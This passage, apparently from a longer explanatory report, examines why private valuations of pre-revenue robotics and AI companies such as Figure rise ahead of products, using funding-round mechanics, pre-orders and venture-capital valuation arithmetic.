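# Private valuations of robotics and AI companies before revenue: why they rise ahead of products, and when they correct

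## What does a start-up's valuation measure?

A start-up's valuation is the price of its newest share multiplied by the total number of its shares. Private investors agree on that price with the company when they buy new shares, and nobody has to revise it until the next such sale. Investors have valued some robotics and AI companies in the billions even though they sell little or nothing. In September 2025 Figure, an American developer of humanoid robots (machines shaped roughly like people), announced a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times that of the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid robot startup Figure raises $1B+ at $39B valuation* (2025).

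### Where the money comes from

The traditional buyer of start-up shares is a venture capital fund, a partnership that raises money, buys stakes in young companies and tries to sell them at a profit. The firm that runs the fund is the general partner. Its backers, the limited partners, include pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and offices that manage rich families' money, and they have no say in day-to-day decisions. A fund typically lasts ten years, according to the US industry's trade association, NVCA (2026), and the general partner usually takes 2% of the committed money each year as a fee, plus 20% of profits above some threshold. On a $1 billion fund, the fee is $20 million a year, whether or not any of the companies succeed.

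Venture capital funds are no longer the only investors in start-ups. Corporations, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and other non-traditional investors took part in about 30% of US venture deals in 2025, but those deals accounted for 83% of the money invested.

A company sells new shares to these investors in funding rounds, each at an agreed price. The first is called the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. A glossary by staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describes the usual pattern. Seed money pays for product development and market research. By Series A the company has a proof of concept and its first customers, by Series B it is scaling up production, and by Series C it may be preparing to list on a stock exchange.

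The link between a funding round's letter and a company's stage is loose. NVCA would expect "meaningful revenue" by Series B or C, but concedes that the labels have drifted from their old meanings. The median seed-stage company in 2025 was valued at $16 million before new investment, which would have been a healthy Series A valuation ten years earlier. The link is even looser in robotics, because a company may need a lot of money before it has a machine to sell. Figure's 2025 round was a Series C, but an outsider can infer little from that label except that the company had sold shares before.

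Investors in a round typically get preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. The difference matters most when the company does badly, because preferred shares carry a liquidation preference, which is the right to collect a set sum before common shareholders get anything if the company closes or is sold. If investors put in $100 million with a right to that amount back, and the company later sells for $80 million, the investors take all of it and common shareholders get nothing. Preferred shares often also come with board seats, vetoes and some protection against later price falls. A valuation that prices every share like a preferred share therefore tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on the terms.

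Investors mostly wait for an "exit" to get their cash out. The company may list on a stock exchange, either by selling shares to the public or by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that has already raised cash. It may also sell itself to another company, or shut down and sell its assets. The SEC's *Exit Strategies and Liquidity* (2024) explains that after a shutdown, shareholders split what remains after debts in order of their liquidation preferences. NVCA counts 49 listings of venture-backed US companies in 2025, worth $105.2 billion, and 1,396 sales to acquirers. Buyers disclosed a price in fewer than one in seven of those sales, and the disclosed prices total $109.0 billion. Holders can also resell their shares to another investor, which brings the company no new money. Such resales came to roughly $106 billion.

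Start-ups now take longer to go public. The median company that listed in 2025 did so 7.85 years after its first venture funding, the longest on record. *Private or Public Equity?* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2022) found that US listings fell from an average of 436 a year in 1991–2000 to 113 a year in 2001–2020. The money raised by venture-backed private companies grew about fourfold between 2002 and 2019, after inflation. A company can now become very large while its only valuation is a private one.

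### Pre-money and post-money

A funding round's valuation can be quoted in two ways. The pre-money valuation is the price of the company before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that price plus the cash. The difference affects how much of the company an investor gets. In an example from the SEC's staff, an investor offers $250,000 at "a $1 million valuation". If the million is pre-money, the investor gets 20% of a company worth $1.25 million. If it is post-money, the investor gets 25%, and the founders' share is worth $750,000 instead of $1 million.

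Now take Figure. The company announced more than $1 billion in commitments at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, so the pre-money valuation was about $38 billion, and the buyers' share of the company was

$1 billion ÷ $39 billion ≈ 2.6%.

That is a minimum, because Figure gave no exact total. If the total was $1.5 billion, the share would be 3.8%. Either way, investors bought only a few percent of the company. The $39 billion comes from applying the price they agreed to pay for new shares to every other share, including the common shares that founders and employees hold, even though nobody bought those other shares at that price.

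Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) do the same calculation in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* for Square, a payments company whose share counts are on record. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new preferred shares at $15.46 each. It then had 388 million shares, counting every class and all stock options, which at $15.46 each gave a valuation of $6 billion. The buyers had paid for 2.5% of the company. Gornall and Strebulaev point out that the formula works well for a listed company with one class of share, but Square had several.

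A down round is a funding round at a lower share price than the one before. The law firm DLA Piper's *Down rounds 101* (2025) offers an equivalent test, which is whether the new pre-money valuation is below the previous post-money valuation. (The two can come apart if the company has issued more shares or options in between, and then the share price is the one to trust.)

In October 2026, for example, Nvidia, a chipmaker and existing Figure shareholder, was reported to have discussed investing another $1 billion in the company. The pre-money valuation was about $38 billion, according to IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The article describes this as the same valuation as a year earlier, which is correct if both figures are pre-money. But investors in the 2025 round bought their shares at a post-money valuation of $39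 billion. If the share count had not changed, a pre-money valuation of $38 billion would make each share worth about 2.6% less than they paid. The reported figures are too rounded to show whether such a deal would be a down round, though many readers would have assumed it was flat.

According to the NVCA, down rounds made up 15.9% of US venture deals in 2025, the highest rate in a decade. That figure can only include companies that raised money again and accepted a price for their shares.

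Between funding rounds, a fund still has to tell its backers what its holdings are worth. The value it reports for a holding with no market price is called a mark. Gornall and Strebulaev found that mutual funds and venture funds typically mark their shares to the price of the latest round, often regardless of which class of share they hold. An early Figure shareholder who did this could have reported a very large gain in September 2025 without selling any shares.

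On an ordinary day, investors trade less than 2.6% of most large listed companies, and people still value those companies by multiplying the last price by all the shares. So the small size of the slice doesn't by itself make a start-up's valuation suspect. Start-up valuations differ from those of listed companies in who can take part in setting the price, how often, and with what information.

### How a private price differs from a stock-market price

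Figure's announcement lists eleven investors, led by Parkway Venture Capital. In a normal round, the lead investor negotiates the price and other terms, and the others invest on the same terms. If Figure's round worked this way, the company negotiated its $39 billion valuation with Parkway alone, and the other ten named investors accepted it.

A start-up's valuation can also be out of date, because it stays fixed between funding rounds. Listed shares are repriced throughout the trading day. SpaceX, for example, listed in the first half of 2026 at $135 a share and was trading around $115 by late July, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). PitchBook-NVCA (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, 41% of American "unicorns", private companies with valuations of $1 billion or more, had not raised money since at least 2022, so their official valuations were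 at least three years old.

Resales could in principle keep these prices current, but the law and the companies both restrict them. Under US rules, investors generally can't freely trade shares that they bought in a private offering. A resale has to be registered or qualify for an exemption, and the SEC's staff list many conditions. Companies add their own restrictions. Figure treats any transfer of its stock without its board's approval as void, and applies the same rule to stakes in special-purpose vehicles, which pool many backers' money to buy shares in one company. It also names four online marketplaces that it believes have tried to arrange unauthorised transfers. The AI developer Anthropic issued a similar warning in May 2026, naming eight firms (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets*, 2026).

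Forge is one of the four marketplaces on Figure's list. In late November 2026, its *Figure AI stock* page showed unregistered visitors a price indicator of $174.00 and a change of $0.00, but hid the highest bid, the lowest offer and the last matched price. This is about the closest thing the public has to a running price for Figure.

Completed resales suggest how out of date an old valuation can be. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (2026) uses completed trades on Forge to compare resale prices with the price at the last round. The median discount was zero for companies that had raised money in 2026, 20% for those that last raised in 2024, and 59% for those that last raised in 2021. These groups probably differ in more than the date of their last round, so The Next Web's conclusion that the market is pricing the year of that round and not the business seems too strong. A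 company that has gone five years without a round may well have tried and failed to get its old price. Most start-ups also have hardly any resale price, because trading is concentrated in a few companies. On Hiive, another resale marketplace, the top 20 companies made up 86% of the value traded in the second quarter of 2026.

Pessimists also have almost no way to act on their view. In a stock market, someone who thinks a company is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. That doesn't work with shares whose transfer is void without the board's consent, because a short seller must be able to borrow and deliver them. Figure also warns investors off forward contracts (agreements to deliver shares later) and digital tokens that represent its shares, which rules out the obvious workarounds. If two of ten investors think a company is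 worth $39 billion and the other eight think it's worth $5 billion, the two buy and the valuation is $39 billion. Such doubt is not rare, even within the industry. Gornall and Strebulaev cite a survey in which 91% of venture capitalists thought unicorns were overvalued.

Outsiders also know very little. A listed company must publish regular financial statements. After a typical private offering in the US, the company files a Form D, which SEC staff describe as a brief notice with basics such as the executives' names, the size of the offering and the date of the first sale. A large investor in a round can ask to see the books, but buyers of resold shares often have no right to see them. Companies value this privacy. NBER's *The Rise of Private Financing for Entrepreneurs* (2022) summarises work by Ewens and Farre-Mensa, who emphasise the growing cost of public disclosure as one reason firms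 stay private.

This means that a mistaken private price can last, though it doesn't prove that private prices are too high. Valuations are often lower when companies go public. By NVCA's count, two-thirds of the unicorns that listed in 2025 did so below their last private valuation.

### What "pre-revenue" covers

Revenue is what customers pay for a company's products and services, so money from investors doesn't count. A pre-revenue company has no sales, or only pilot income that is negligible compared with its valuation.

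The term "pre-revenue" covers companies at different stages. Some have no product, only a prototype, a research model or a video of a robot folding laundry. Others have a pilot, in which a customer tries a few machines for a limited time and perhaps pays something for them. A pilot is evidence of interest, but a carmaker that pays to try three robots hasn't shown that it would pay full price for three hundred. Once customers buy on ordinary terms and reorder, the company has early sales and is no longer pre-revenue, though its valuation may still be far out of proportion to what it earns.

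The line between a pilot and early sales is blurry, and companies have every reason to describe pilots as sales. For judging a price, the label matters less than the size of the income relative to the valuation. An imaginary company with $3 million of pilot income and a $3 billion valuation is valued at a thousand times that income. If the pilot income doubled, the same valuation would still be five hundred times as large, so the investors must be paying for something other than the pilots.

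So the questions are why such prices move so far before there is a product to sell, and when they fall. Falls are harder to observe because a company with enough cash can delay its next funding round, and its old valuation stands until then.

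## How far have valuations run ahead of products?

Figure first sold shares to outside investors in May 2023, when it was about a year old and had not finished a robot. The round raised $70 million, and a source close to the company put its value at over $400 million, according to Reuters' *AI startup Figure raises $70 million to build humanoid robots* (2023). Less than two and a half years later, its valuation was $39 billion. Figure is a useful first example because four of its valuations are public, including one from reported talks.

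### Figure's price and Figure's robots

| Date | Valuation | Multiple of previous valuation | Months since previous | What Figure had shown or sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Over $400 million | First outside round | – | No finished robot |
| February 2024 | $2.6 billion | At most 6.5 | 9 | A short video of a robot walking; an agreement with BMW |
| September 2025 | $39 billion | 15 | 19 | A second robot model; work at a BMW plant; an hour of package handling; little or no revenue |
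| October 2026 (talks) | $38 billion before new money | About 1 | 13 | Hundreds of robots built; few published figures on their use by customers |

Figure had very little to show when its valuation reached $2.6 billion. In November 2023 it had no prototype ready for the market and had recently released a 38-second video of its robot walking through a test facility (Fortune, 2023). Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive, was already talking about selling "millions of humanoids, billions maybe". In January 2024 Figure agreed with BMW to bring its robots into BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A few weeks later (TIME, *Brett Adcock*), investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and Jeff Bezos put in $675 million (Varghese and Hu, 2024). The same day, Figure announced a collaboration with OpenAI on AI models for its robots (Figure, 2024).

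Investors seem to have agreed on the jump to $39 billion well before it was announced. According to OODA Loop, Bloomberg had reported talks at $39.5 billion in February 2025, seven months before the announcement and only a year after the previous round. Most of what persuaded investors had therefore probably happened by then. Between that round and the talks, Figure had unveiled its second model, Figure 02, which Adcock said could do 80% to 90% of manual human tasks. It had also put robots to work at BMW, although Fortune (2025) found disparities between Adcock's account of that work and BMW's. The hour of uninterrupted package handling that OODA Loop describes came after the Bloomberg report, so it can't explain a price that investors were already discussing.

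Revenue doesn't explain the jump either. In September 2025, Ma, Mascarenhas and Pau in The Information listed Figure among the humanoid start-ups that had raised money despite having little or no revenue. Figure's announcement of the round was mostly about spending the money on more manufacturing, computing power and training data.

A 15-fold rise in valuation doesn't quite mean that early investors multiplied their money by 15, because their gain runs from one round's post-money valuation to the next round's pre-money valuation. If Figure's $2.6 billion was post-money and the company issued no other shares in between, the price of a share rose

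$38 billion ÷ $2.6 billion ≈ 14.6 times.

If the $2.6 billion was pre-money, the company was worth about $3.3 billion after the investment, and the share price rose only 11.6 times. Any shares or options Figure issued in the meantime would lower both numbers. The paper gain over 19 months was still very large.

Since then Figure's valuation has stopped rising, and the company has built most of its robots. It unveiled its third model, Figure 03, in October 2025. By April 2026 it had produced more than 350, according to eWeek's *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push*. By early November it had built the 1,000th, at a cost 90% below the previous model's, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*. In September Figure published results from 30 homes in which it had not trained its AI system. The robots completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%.

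These are the company's own numbers, and nobody independent has tested the home demonstrations. If the numbers are right, Figure's valuation rose 15-fold while it had a few prototypes, then stayed about the same as it grew to a thousand machines. One reading is that investors in 2025 had already paid for the progress of 2026.

Figure still has some way to go in selling its robots. Adcock said in November that the company had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Leader spotlight*, 2026). If so, most of the robots it has built have not gone to customers. Figure has named some customers, including BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands, but has published few numbers on deployments. Adcock says that sales to households will have to wait until the robots have proved safe and reliable.

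### Did Nvidia's investment go through?

The $1 billion investment that Nvidia discussed in October 2026 would have kept Figure's price about flat. If Nvidia were the only investor in the round, the post-money valuation would be $39 billion, the same as the 2025 headline figure.

No report of a completed deal had appeared by early December 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still gave $39 billion as Figure's last valuation. Figure's reported cash is the one hint that new money had come in. In September, Koetsier (2026), in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*, put Figure's total fundraising at $1.9 billion. Two months later he reported that it had over $2 billion in cash. A company that has paid engineers for four years and has little revenue should have less cash than it has raised, so either new money arrived in the autumn or the first total was too low.

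Nscale, a London cloud-computing company, agreed in September to invest in Figure, but neither company seems to have published the amount. Fundraising totals for private companies are also often unreliable. Before the round that valued Figure at $39 billion, OODA Loop put the company's total fundraising at $2.34 billion, including a $1.5 billion round that three other firms were supposed to have led. Part of a new round may have closed, but the public numbers don't show that or a new valuation.

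Figure will need more money. Its agreement with Nscale commits it to $3.5 billion of computing, with plans to exceed $6 billion, and Figure expects the first equipment to start running in the second half of 2027. The initial commitment is nearly twice what Koetsier says the company had raised. Figure could pay for it with sales it doesn't yet have, with loans or by selling more shares. Selling shares at a lower price would dilute its existing owners much more.

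### Asking prices

Another humanoid developer, 1X, sought a jump in valuation almost as large as Figure's in less than half the time. In September 2025, the same month Figure announced its round, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Øivind Børnich, told investors and employees that the company was trying to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of at least $10 billion, Ma and colleagues reported. That was more than 12 times its valuation in a round eight months earlier, which was around $800 million or less if the target was $10 billion. 1X was about ten years old.

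Reported fundraising talks are weaker evidence than completed deals. In two cases where the talks can be compared with the deal that followed, the company raised less than the talks had suggested. Bloomberg reported that Figure was seeking $1.5 billion, and the company announced "more than $1 billion". Agile Robots, a Munich company, was discussing a raise of about $800 million in mid-2026 and raised $500 million in November. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to treat the 1X number as what the company hoped for.

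The same caution applies to Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for controlling robots. In October 2026 it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. It had no revenue, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Its models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The company introduced its first general model, π0, in October 2024.

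Physical Intelligence does have working models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a later model, π0.7, folded clothes using two industrial robot arms. The model had learned to fold on much smaller hobby-grade hardware and had been trained on the industrial arms only for other tasks. A model that carries skills from one machine to another could in principle be sold to every robot maker. The same article describes the models as "already deployed with partners" for folding laundry and packing orders. If Dina is right that there is no revenue, the partners aren't paying, or are paying too little to count.

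Skild AI, which also develops general-purpose robot models, attracted SoftBank's interest on similar evidence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by December 2025 Skild had published videos of robots picking up dishes and climbing stairs, and had announced partnerships with an LG subsidiary and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The American Bazaar reported that Skild's pilot projects had impressed SoftBank, and that experts warned general-purpose robots could be years from widespread use.

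Some founders would agree with that warning. Psibot, a Shanghai company, reached a valuation of $1.48 billion in July 2026 for its work on "world models", which predict how a robot's surroundings will change. Its founder says the field's "GPT-2 moment" is two years away (Dina, 2026, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*). OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Robotics may well not follow the same timetable, but if it does, Psibot's investors will wait over five years for a mass-market product.

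AI labs with no connection to robots have also raised money before they had a product on sale. Two examples are Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both founded by former OpenAI executives.

### The rounds of 2026

The table below lists six companies that raised money in 2026 or were trying to. The fourth column gives the new money as a share of the valuation, assuming the valuation includes the new money.

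| Company | Date | Valuation | New money as share of valuation | What it had shown or sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence (talks) | October | About $20 billion | At least 5% | AI models in use with partners; no revenue |
| Agile Robots | November | $8.5 billion | 6% | Sales of a small robot to universities and laboratories; about 2,000 humanoids planned for the year |
| Neura Robotics | June | $7 billion | Up to 20% | More than $1 billion of orders and possible orders, by its own count |
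| Humanoid | July | $1.35 billion | 11% | 34,000 pre-orders, by its own count; one binding order for 1,000 to 2,000 robots |
| Walden Robotics | July | $1.1 billion | 27% | First deliveries; a pilot at a Toyota plant |
| Standard Bots | June | $1 billion | 20% | Robot arms, from its own factory |

Private companies seldom publish their revenue, so outsiders have to judge them by what they make and who is buying it. Standard Bots and Agile Robots look most like ordinary businesses. Standard Bots makes robot arms on Long Island and raised $200 million to expand its factory there, according to Dina (2026), in *Standard Bots hits $1bn valuation in $200M robotics raise*. Agile Robots sells a robot of about 40 kilograms to universities and laboratories. Manufacturers such as Audi are still testing its larger machines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots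 at $8.5B*.

Physical Intelligence is at the other extreme, and the remaining three are in between. Agility, which makes humanoid robots, will have to publish its sales because it began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026.

These valuations don't track output very well, and having a product to sell doesn't guarantee a higher one. Agile Robots expects to make about 2,000 humanoids in 2026 and to double or triple that in 2027. Figure had made about 1,000 of its current model by November, in roughly a year, yet it is valued at more than four times as much as Agile Robots. Walden reached a valuation of $1.1 billion when it was six months old, slightly more than that of Standard Bots, which has a working factory. Investors may have good reasons for this, because the market for robot arms is known, while nobody knows how large the market for a general-purpose robot would be.

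Walden is also less new than its age suggests, because it came out of Toyota's robotics research laboratory. Toyota co-led its seed round of about $300 million, according to InternetUA's *Американський стартап-розробник роботів Walden Robotics оцінили у $1,1 млрд* (2026). In the Toyota pilot, a robot on wheels works eight-hour shifts in a North American plant, loading and unloading car parts and cleaning equipment. That is more than Figure had when it was valued at $2.6 billion, but the customer in Walden's pilot owns part of the company.

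### Pre-orders in place of revenue

Companies with little revenue often report orders instead, but these vary widely in how firmly they commit the customer. A binding order obliges the customer to pay if the company delivers, while a pre-order can be as little as an expression of interest that the customer may withdraw at no cost.

Humanoid, a London company founded in 2024, claims 34,000 pre-orders (Stanciuc, *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, 2026). Its binding agreement is with the German parts maker Schaeffler, which will take 1,000 to 2,000 wheeled robots by 2032 (SiliconANGLE, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*, 2026). That is 3% to 6% of the pre-orders, or at most a few hundred robots a year over six years. Humanoid's $1.35 billion valuation equals about $40,000 per pre-order, but between $675,000 and $1.35 million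 per robot in the binding order.

An investor who accepts the 34,000 figure would therefore start from a number at least 17 times as large as an investor who counts only signed contracts. Schaeffler, the customer with the binding order, also bought shares in the round.

Neura Robotics, another German company, reports a figure that is harder to take apart. Its "order backlog and strategic deployment pipeline" exceeds $1 billion, according to Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026). A backlog normally means orders that customers have signed and the company has yet to fill, and a pipeline means sales that the company hopes to make. If nine-tenths of the billion is backlog, Neura has an impressive business. If nine-tenths is pipeline, it mostly has a list of people to call. The total is the same either way. (Neura's funding is conditional too, since it gets the full $1.4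 billion only if it meets performance milestones.)

### Large valuations, small purchases

In 2024 Figure's new investors put in $675 million at a $2.6 billion valuation, which bought them about a quarter of the company. The 2025 investors may have bought as little as 2.6%. The pattern was similar in the 2026 rounds. Investors at the two highest valuations put in around 5% or 6% of the valuation, and those at lower valuations mostly put in a larger share. Neura is an exception, although its 20% assumes it meets all its milestones.

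A valuation is weaker evidence of what a company is worth when investors buy only a small share of it. Figure found investors for about $1 billion at a price of $39 billion. Selling a quarter of the company at that price would have required about $10 billion. According to Tech Times, investors put a little over $6 billion into all humanoid companies in 2025. Figure would almost certainly have had to accept a lower price to raise $10 billion.

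The intervals between rounds follow no such pattern and have not consistently shortened in the boom. 1X went back to investors after eight months, but Figure waited nine months, then 19, and then at least another 13. Agile Robots first passed $1 billion in 2021, in a round led by SoftBank, and took another five years to reach $8.5 billion. Humanoid reached $1 billion in about two years, and Walden, which inherited a laboratory, did so in six months. Only Walden was much faster than Figure, which had passed $2 billion by February 2024, within about two years of its founding.

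### How typical are these companies?

All of these companies raised money, or at least got close enough for reporters to hear about it. A robotics company that looks for investors and finds none doesn't announce it. A list of announced rounds will therefore show prices rising even if most companies in the field are struggling.

Robotics companies raised $6.1 billion in venture capital in 2024, up 19% from 2023, according to *Billion-Bot Future*. Figure's February round made up 11% of that total. In 2025, humanoid companies alone raised about as much as all robotics companies had in 2024, if Tech Times' total is comparable, and Figure accounted for roughly a sixth of it. The two totals probably rest on different counts and definitions of a robotics company, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of growth. Those differences are less likely to explain the concentration of funding, because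 one company with little or no revenue received a large share in both years.

Some of the rise came from a broader increase in start-up funding. US start-up funding grew by 75.6% in the first half of 2025, mainly because of enthusiasm for AI, according to PitchBook figures in DealStreetAsia's *Robotics startup Figure valued at $39b in Series C funding round*. More money in the market tends to raise all start-ups' valuations, and robotics companies that describe themselves as AI companies were well placed to benefit. But this can't be the main reason for a 15-fold increase, because most start-ups didn't have one.

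Most start-ups had no such valuations. Walden's seed round valued the company at about $800 million before the new money, 50 times the NVCA's 2025 median for American seed-stage companies. Many unicorns have gone years without a funding round, so they have no new valuation to report.

To work out how often a robotics company's valuation multiplies, one would have to follow every company that raised money in a given year, such as 2023, including those that never raised again. That group would include Figure, but also companies that had a walking robot and a short video in 2023 and are now largely forgotten.

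## How do investors price a company with no revenue?

Investors usually value an established company by its profits. For a company that has none, McKinsey's *Valuing high-tech companies* recommends estimating how large the market will become, what share of it the company could win and how profitable it could be, then working backward to a value today.

### The venture capital method

The best-known way to price a company with no revenue is the venture capital method, which Scherlis and Sahlman set out for business students in *Method for Valuing High-Risk, Long-Term Investments*. Investors forecast what the company will be worth in, say, five years, then discount that value (convert it into a smaller sum today) at a high annual rate such as 50%. At that rate, $100 million in five years is worth about $13 million now.

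The investor begins with the exit. *Valuation of Pre-revenue Companies* (2007), a guide from the Kauffman Foundation, imagines a start-up that will have sales of $50 million in its exit year and keep 15% of them as profit. If similar companies sell for 12 times their yearly profit, the exit value is $90 million. The investor will own a smaller slice by then, because the company will have sold more shares along the way, so the next step is to multiply by the fraction of the slice that survives this dilution. Dividing by the required return gives the price today:

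post-money valuation = exit value × share kept ÷ (1 + required return)^years

As a shortcut, the Kauffman guide combines dilution and return into one number. For a start-up's first professional round, it calls for an exit value of 30 times the post-money valuation, so the company with a $90 million exit value is worth $3 million today. The guide argues that this isn't greedy, because later rounds may cut the investor's return by a factor of three to five, leaving six to ten times, and three to five companies in a typical portfolio of ten fail completely.

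### What Figure's price implies

The formula also works in reverse. Take Figure's $39 billion valuation and assume that investors will exit after seven years, require 30% a year and keep 70% of their slice. Figure's investors haven't published their own assumptions, but these are fairly ordinary ones. The exit value must then be

$39 billion × 1.30^7 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $350 billion.

To convert that into a number of robots, suppose Figure keeps 20% of its sales as profit and buyers at the exit pay 25 times profit. The company would then be worth five times its sales, so it would need $70 billion in annual sales by 2032. 龙, in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, reports that Goldman Sachs's latest forecast for humanoids is 890,000 robots worldwide in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035. The 2035 market would be worth $138 billion, or about $21,000 per robot. At that price, Figure would have to sell 3.3 million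 robots in 2032. If the market grows at a constant annual rate between 2030 and 2035, the whole industry will sell about 2 million that year.

Renting the robots out doesn't make the target much easier to reach, because Figure would need to rent out 5.8 million of them at $12,000 a year each. Morgan Stanley expected only 13 million humanoids to be in use worldwide by 2035, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025).

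Waiting for a larger market doesn't help either, because the required return keeps compounding. For an exit in 2035, Figure would have to be worth about $770 billion. That would require sales of $154 billion, more than Goldman's forecast for the entire market.

The multiple of sales is probably the weakest assumption in this calculation. Buyers pay more for a company that is still growing fast. At 15 times sales, Figure would need only $23 billion of revenue in 2032, or 1.1 million robots, which would still be more than half the market.

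Figure's own plans were ambitious but smaller. In 2024 it was aiming for $9 billion of revenue by 2029, according to OODA Loop's *UPS Explores Humanoid Robots As Figure AI Secures $675M*. If it meets that target, it will have to double its sales in each of the three years after that to reach $70 billion.

A quicker calculation makes the price look easier to justify. Advisor Perspectives (2025) multiplies $12,000 of annual rent per robot by Figure's target of 100,000 robots a year by 2028, which gives $1.2 billion in potential 2028 revenue. Figure's $39 billion valuation is about 32 times that, a high multiple but not unheard of for a fast-growing company. But the calculation compares today's price with revenue three years away, and leaves out the return investors want for waiting and the dilution they will suffer in the meantime.

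### The hidden probability

Investors who require a return of 30% a year set the rate that high because the forecast assumes the company succeeds, and most don't. They expect to earn less than 30% on average. *Valuation of Early-Stage Ventures* (Keeley, Punjabi and Turki) describes the method's high rates as a way to offset optimistic forecasts.

It is clearer to separate the two. Suppose investors want an average return of 15% a year and give Figure a 10% chance of success, with nothing left if it fails. The exit value in the successful case must then be

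$39 billion × 1.15^7 ÷ (0.70 × 0.10) ≈ $1.5 trillion.

Only the world's largest listed companies have reached a value of $1.5 trillion. At five times sales, Figure would need $300 billion of sales a year to be worth that much, more than twice what Goldman Sachs forecasts for all humanoid robots in 2035.

The answer is so much larger than $350 billion because the 30% rate includes an unstated probability of success. Over seven years, requiring 30% a year is the same as requiring 15% and assuming a 42% chance of success. An investor who justifies Figure's price with a 30% return and a $350 billion exit is therefore quite optimistic about the company, perhaps without realizing it.

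Almost all of the value in Figure's current price has to come from very large outcomes. To support that price, the average exit value across all outcomes has to be about $148 billion. Figure might instead become a decent business that someone buys for $30 billion, but a 30% chance of that sale adds only $9 billion to the average.

### Paying for one stage at a time

Investors pay in stages and can stop after bad news, which makes a risky project worth more than it would be as the single bet assumed so far. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. As a single bet it loses $10 on average, but a cheap early test can make it worthwhile.

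The same reasoning works with sums closer to those in robotics. Suppose that testing a new robot costs $0.1 billion, and that the test has a one-in-ten chance of success. After a success, investors can spend another $1 billion on building the business, which then has an even chance of being worth $20 billion. Otherwise it is worth nothing. (Ignore interest.)

If investors had to commit all $1.1 billion at the start, they would have a 5% chance of $20 billion, which has an expected value of $1 billion. They would lose $0.1 billion on average, so they should refuse.

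If they can stop after a failed test, they spend the second sum only when the odds are good. At that point the project is worth

0.5 × $20 billion − $1 billion = $9 billion.

They have a one-in-ten chance of getting there, which is worth $0.9 billion, or $0.8 billion after subtracting the $0.1 billion cost of the test. The robot and its market are the same as before, so the whole improvement comes from being able to quit.

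A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. Keeley, Punjabi and Turki treat a new venture as a series of call options, in which investors in each funding round buy the right to take part in the next stage.

Once investors have paid for the test, but before anyone knows the result, the company is worth $0.9 billion. If it passes, it is worth $9 billion, so its share price rises tenfold before it has sold anything. Both prices are fair, because the early investors had a nine in ten chance of losing everything.

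So a huge jump in valuation doesn't by itself show that investors are being irrational, but fair pricing limits how often such jumps can happen. If more than one company in ten rose tenfold in a short time, an investor could make money by buying shares in all the companies. Figure's share price rose by a factor of up to 14.6 in 19 months. If investors require a return of 15% a year, fair prices would allow a rise that large for at most about one company in 12. If a third of the humanoid companies that raised money in early 2024 had risen as much, either the early prices would have been too low or the later ones too high.

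The tenfold jump also depends on the test separating winners from losers, which a demonstration under conditions the company chose may not do. And somebody must be willing to provide the $1 billion when it is needed.

Tests also have to be cheap compared with the full investment. Kerr and colleagues describe how venture capitalists invested heavily in biofuel and solar technologies, learned that no one could tell whether they were profitable until they worked at large scale, and largely withdrew. The cost of testing robots probably falls somewhere between that of software and power plants. Building a few dozen machines can show whether a robot can fold a shirt, but not what the ten-thousandth robot will cost or how often it will break down.

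### A few investments earn most of the money

Kerr and colleagues studied American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and these produced about half of the gross returns. They had to estimate many of the exit values, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

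Investors also struggle to tell in advance which companies will be in the 6%. Kerr and colleagues obtained records from one successful venture firm, where partners had scored each company at the time of the first investment. The scores barely predicted eventual returns, with a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This may understate the partners' skill, since the data include only companies they had chosen to fund.

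These lopsided returns make investors worry less about overpaying than about missing a big winner. In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 its stake was worth 320 times as much. If Sequoia had paid double for the same stake, it would still have made 160 times its money. Another firm, Bessemer, passed on a chance to meet Google's founders. An investor who overpays for a failure loses only the money it put in, which is far less than it would forgo by haggling over the next Google and missing the deal.

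This argument holds for Google but fails as a general policy, because investors can't tell in advance which company will be the next Google. If they are willing to pay high prices, they will pay them for the failures too. A fund that would have tripled its money at normal prices will get back only one and a half times its money if it pays double for everything.

Competition makes overpaying more likely because the investor with the highest estimate tends to win the deal, a problem economists call the winner's curse. It is worst when estimates are inaccurate, and a correlation of 0.1 suggests that they are very inaccurate. A careful investor would correct for this by offering less than its estimate, but an investor that mostly fears missing the company that succeeds will be tempted to offer more.

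### What investors say they do

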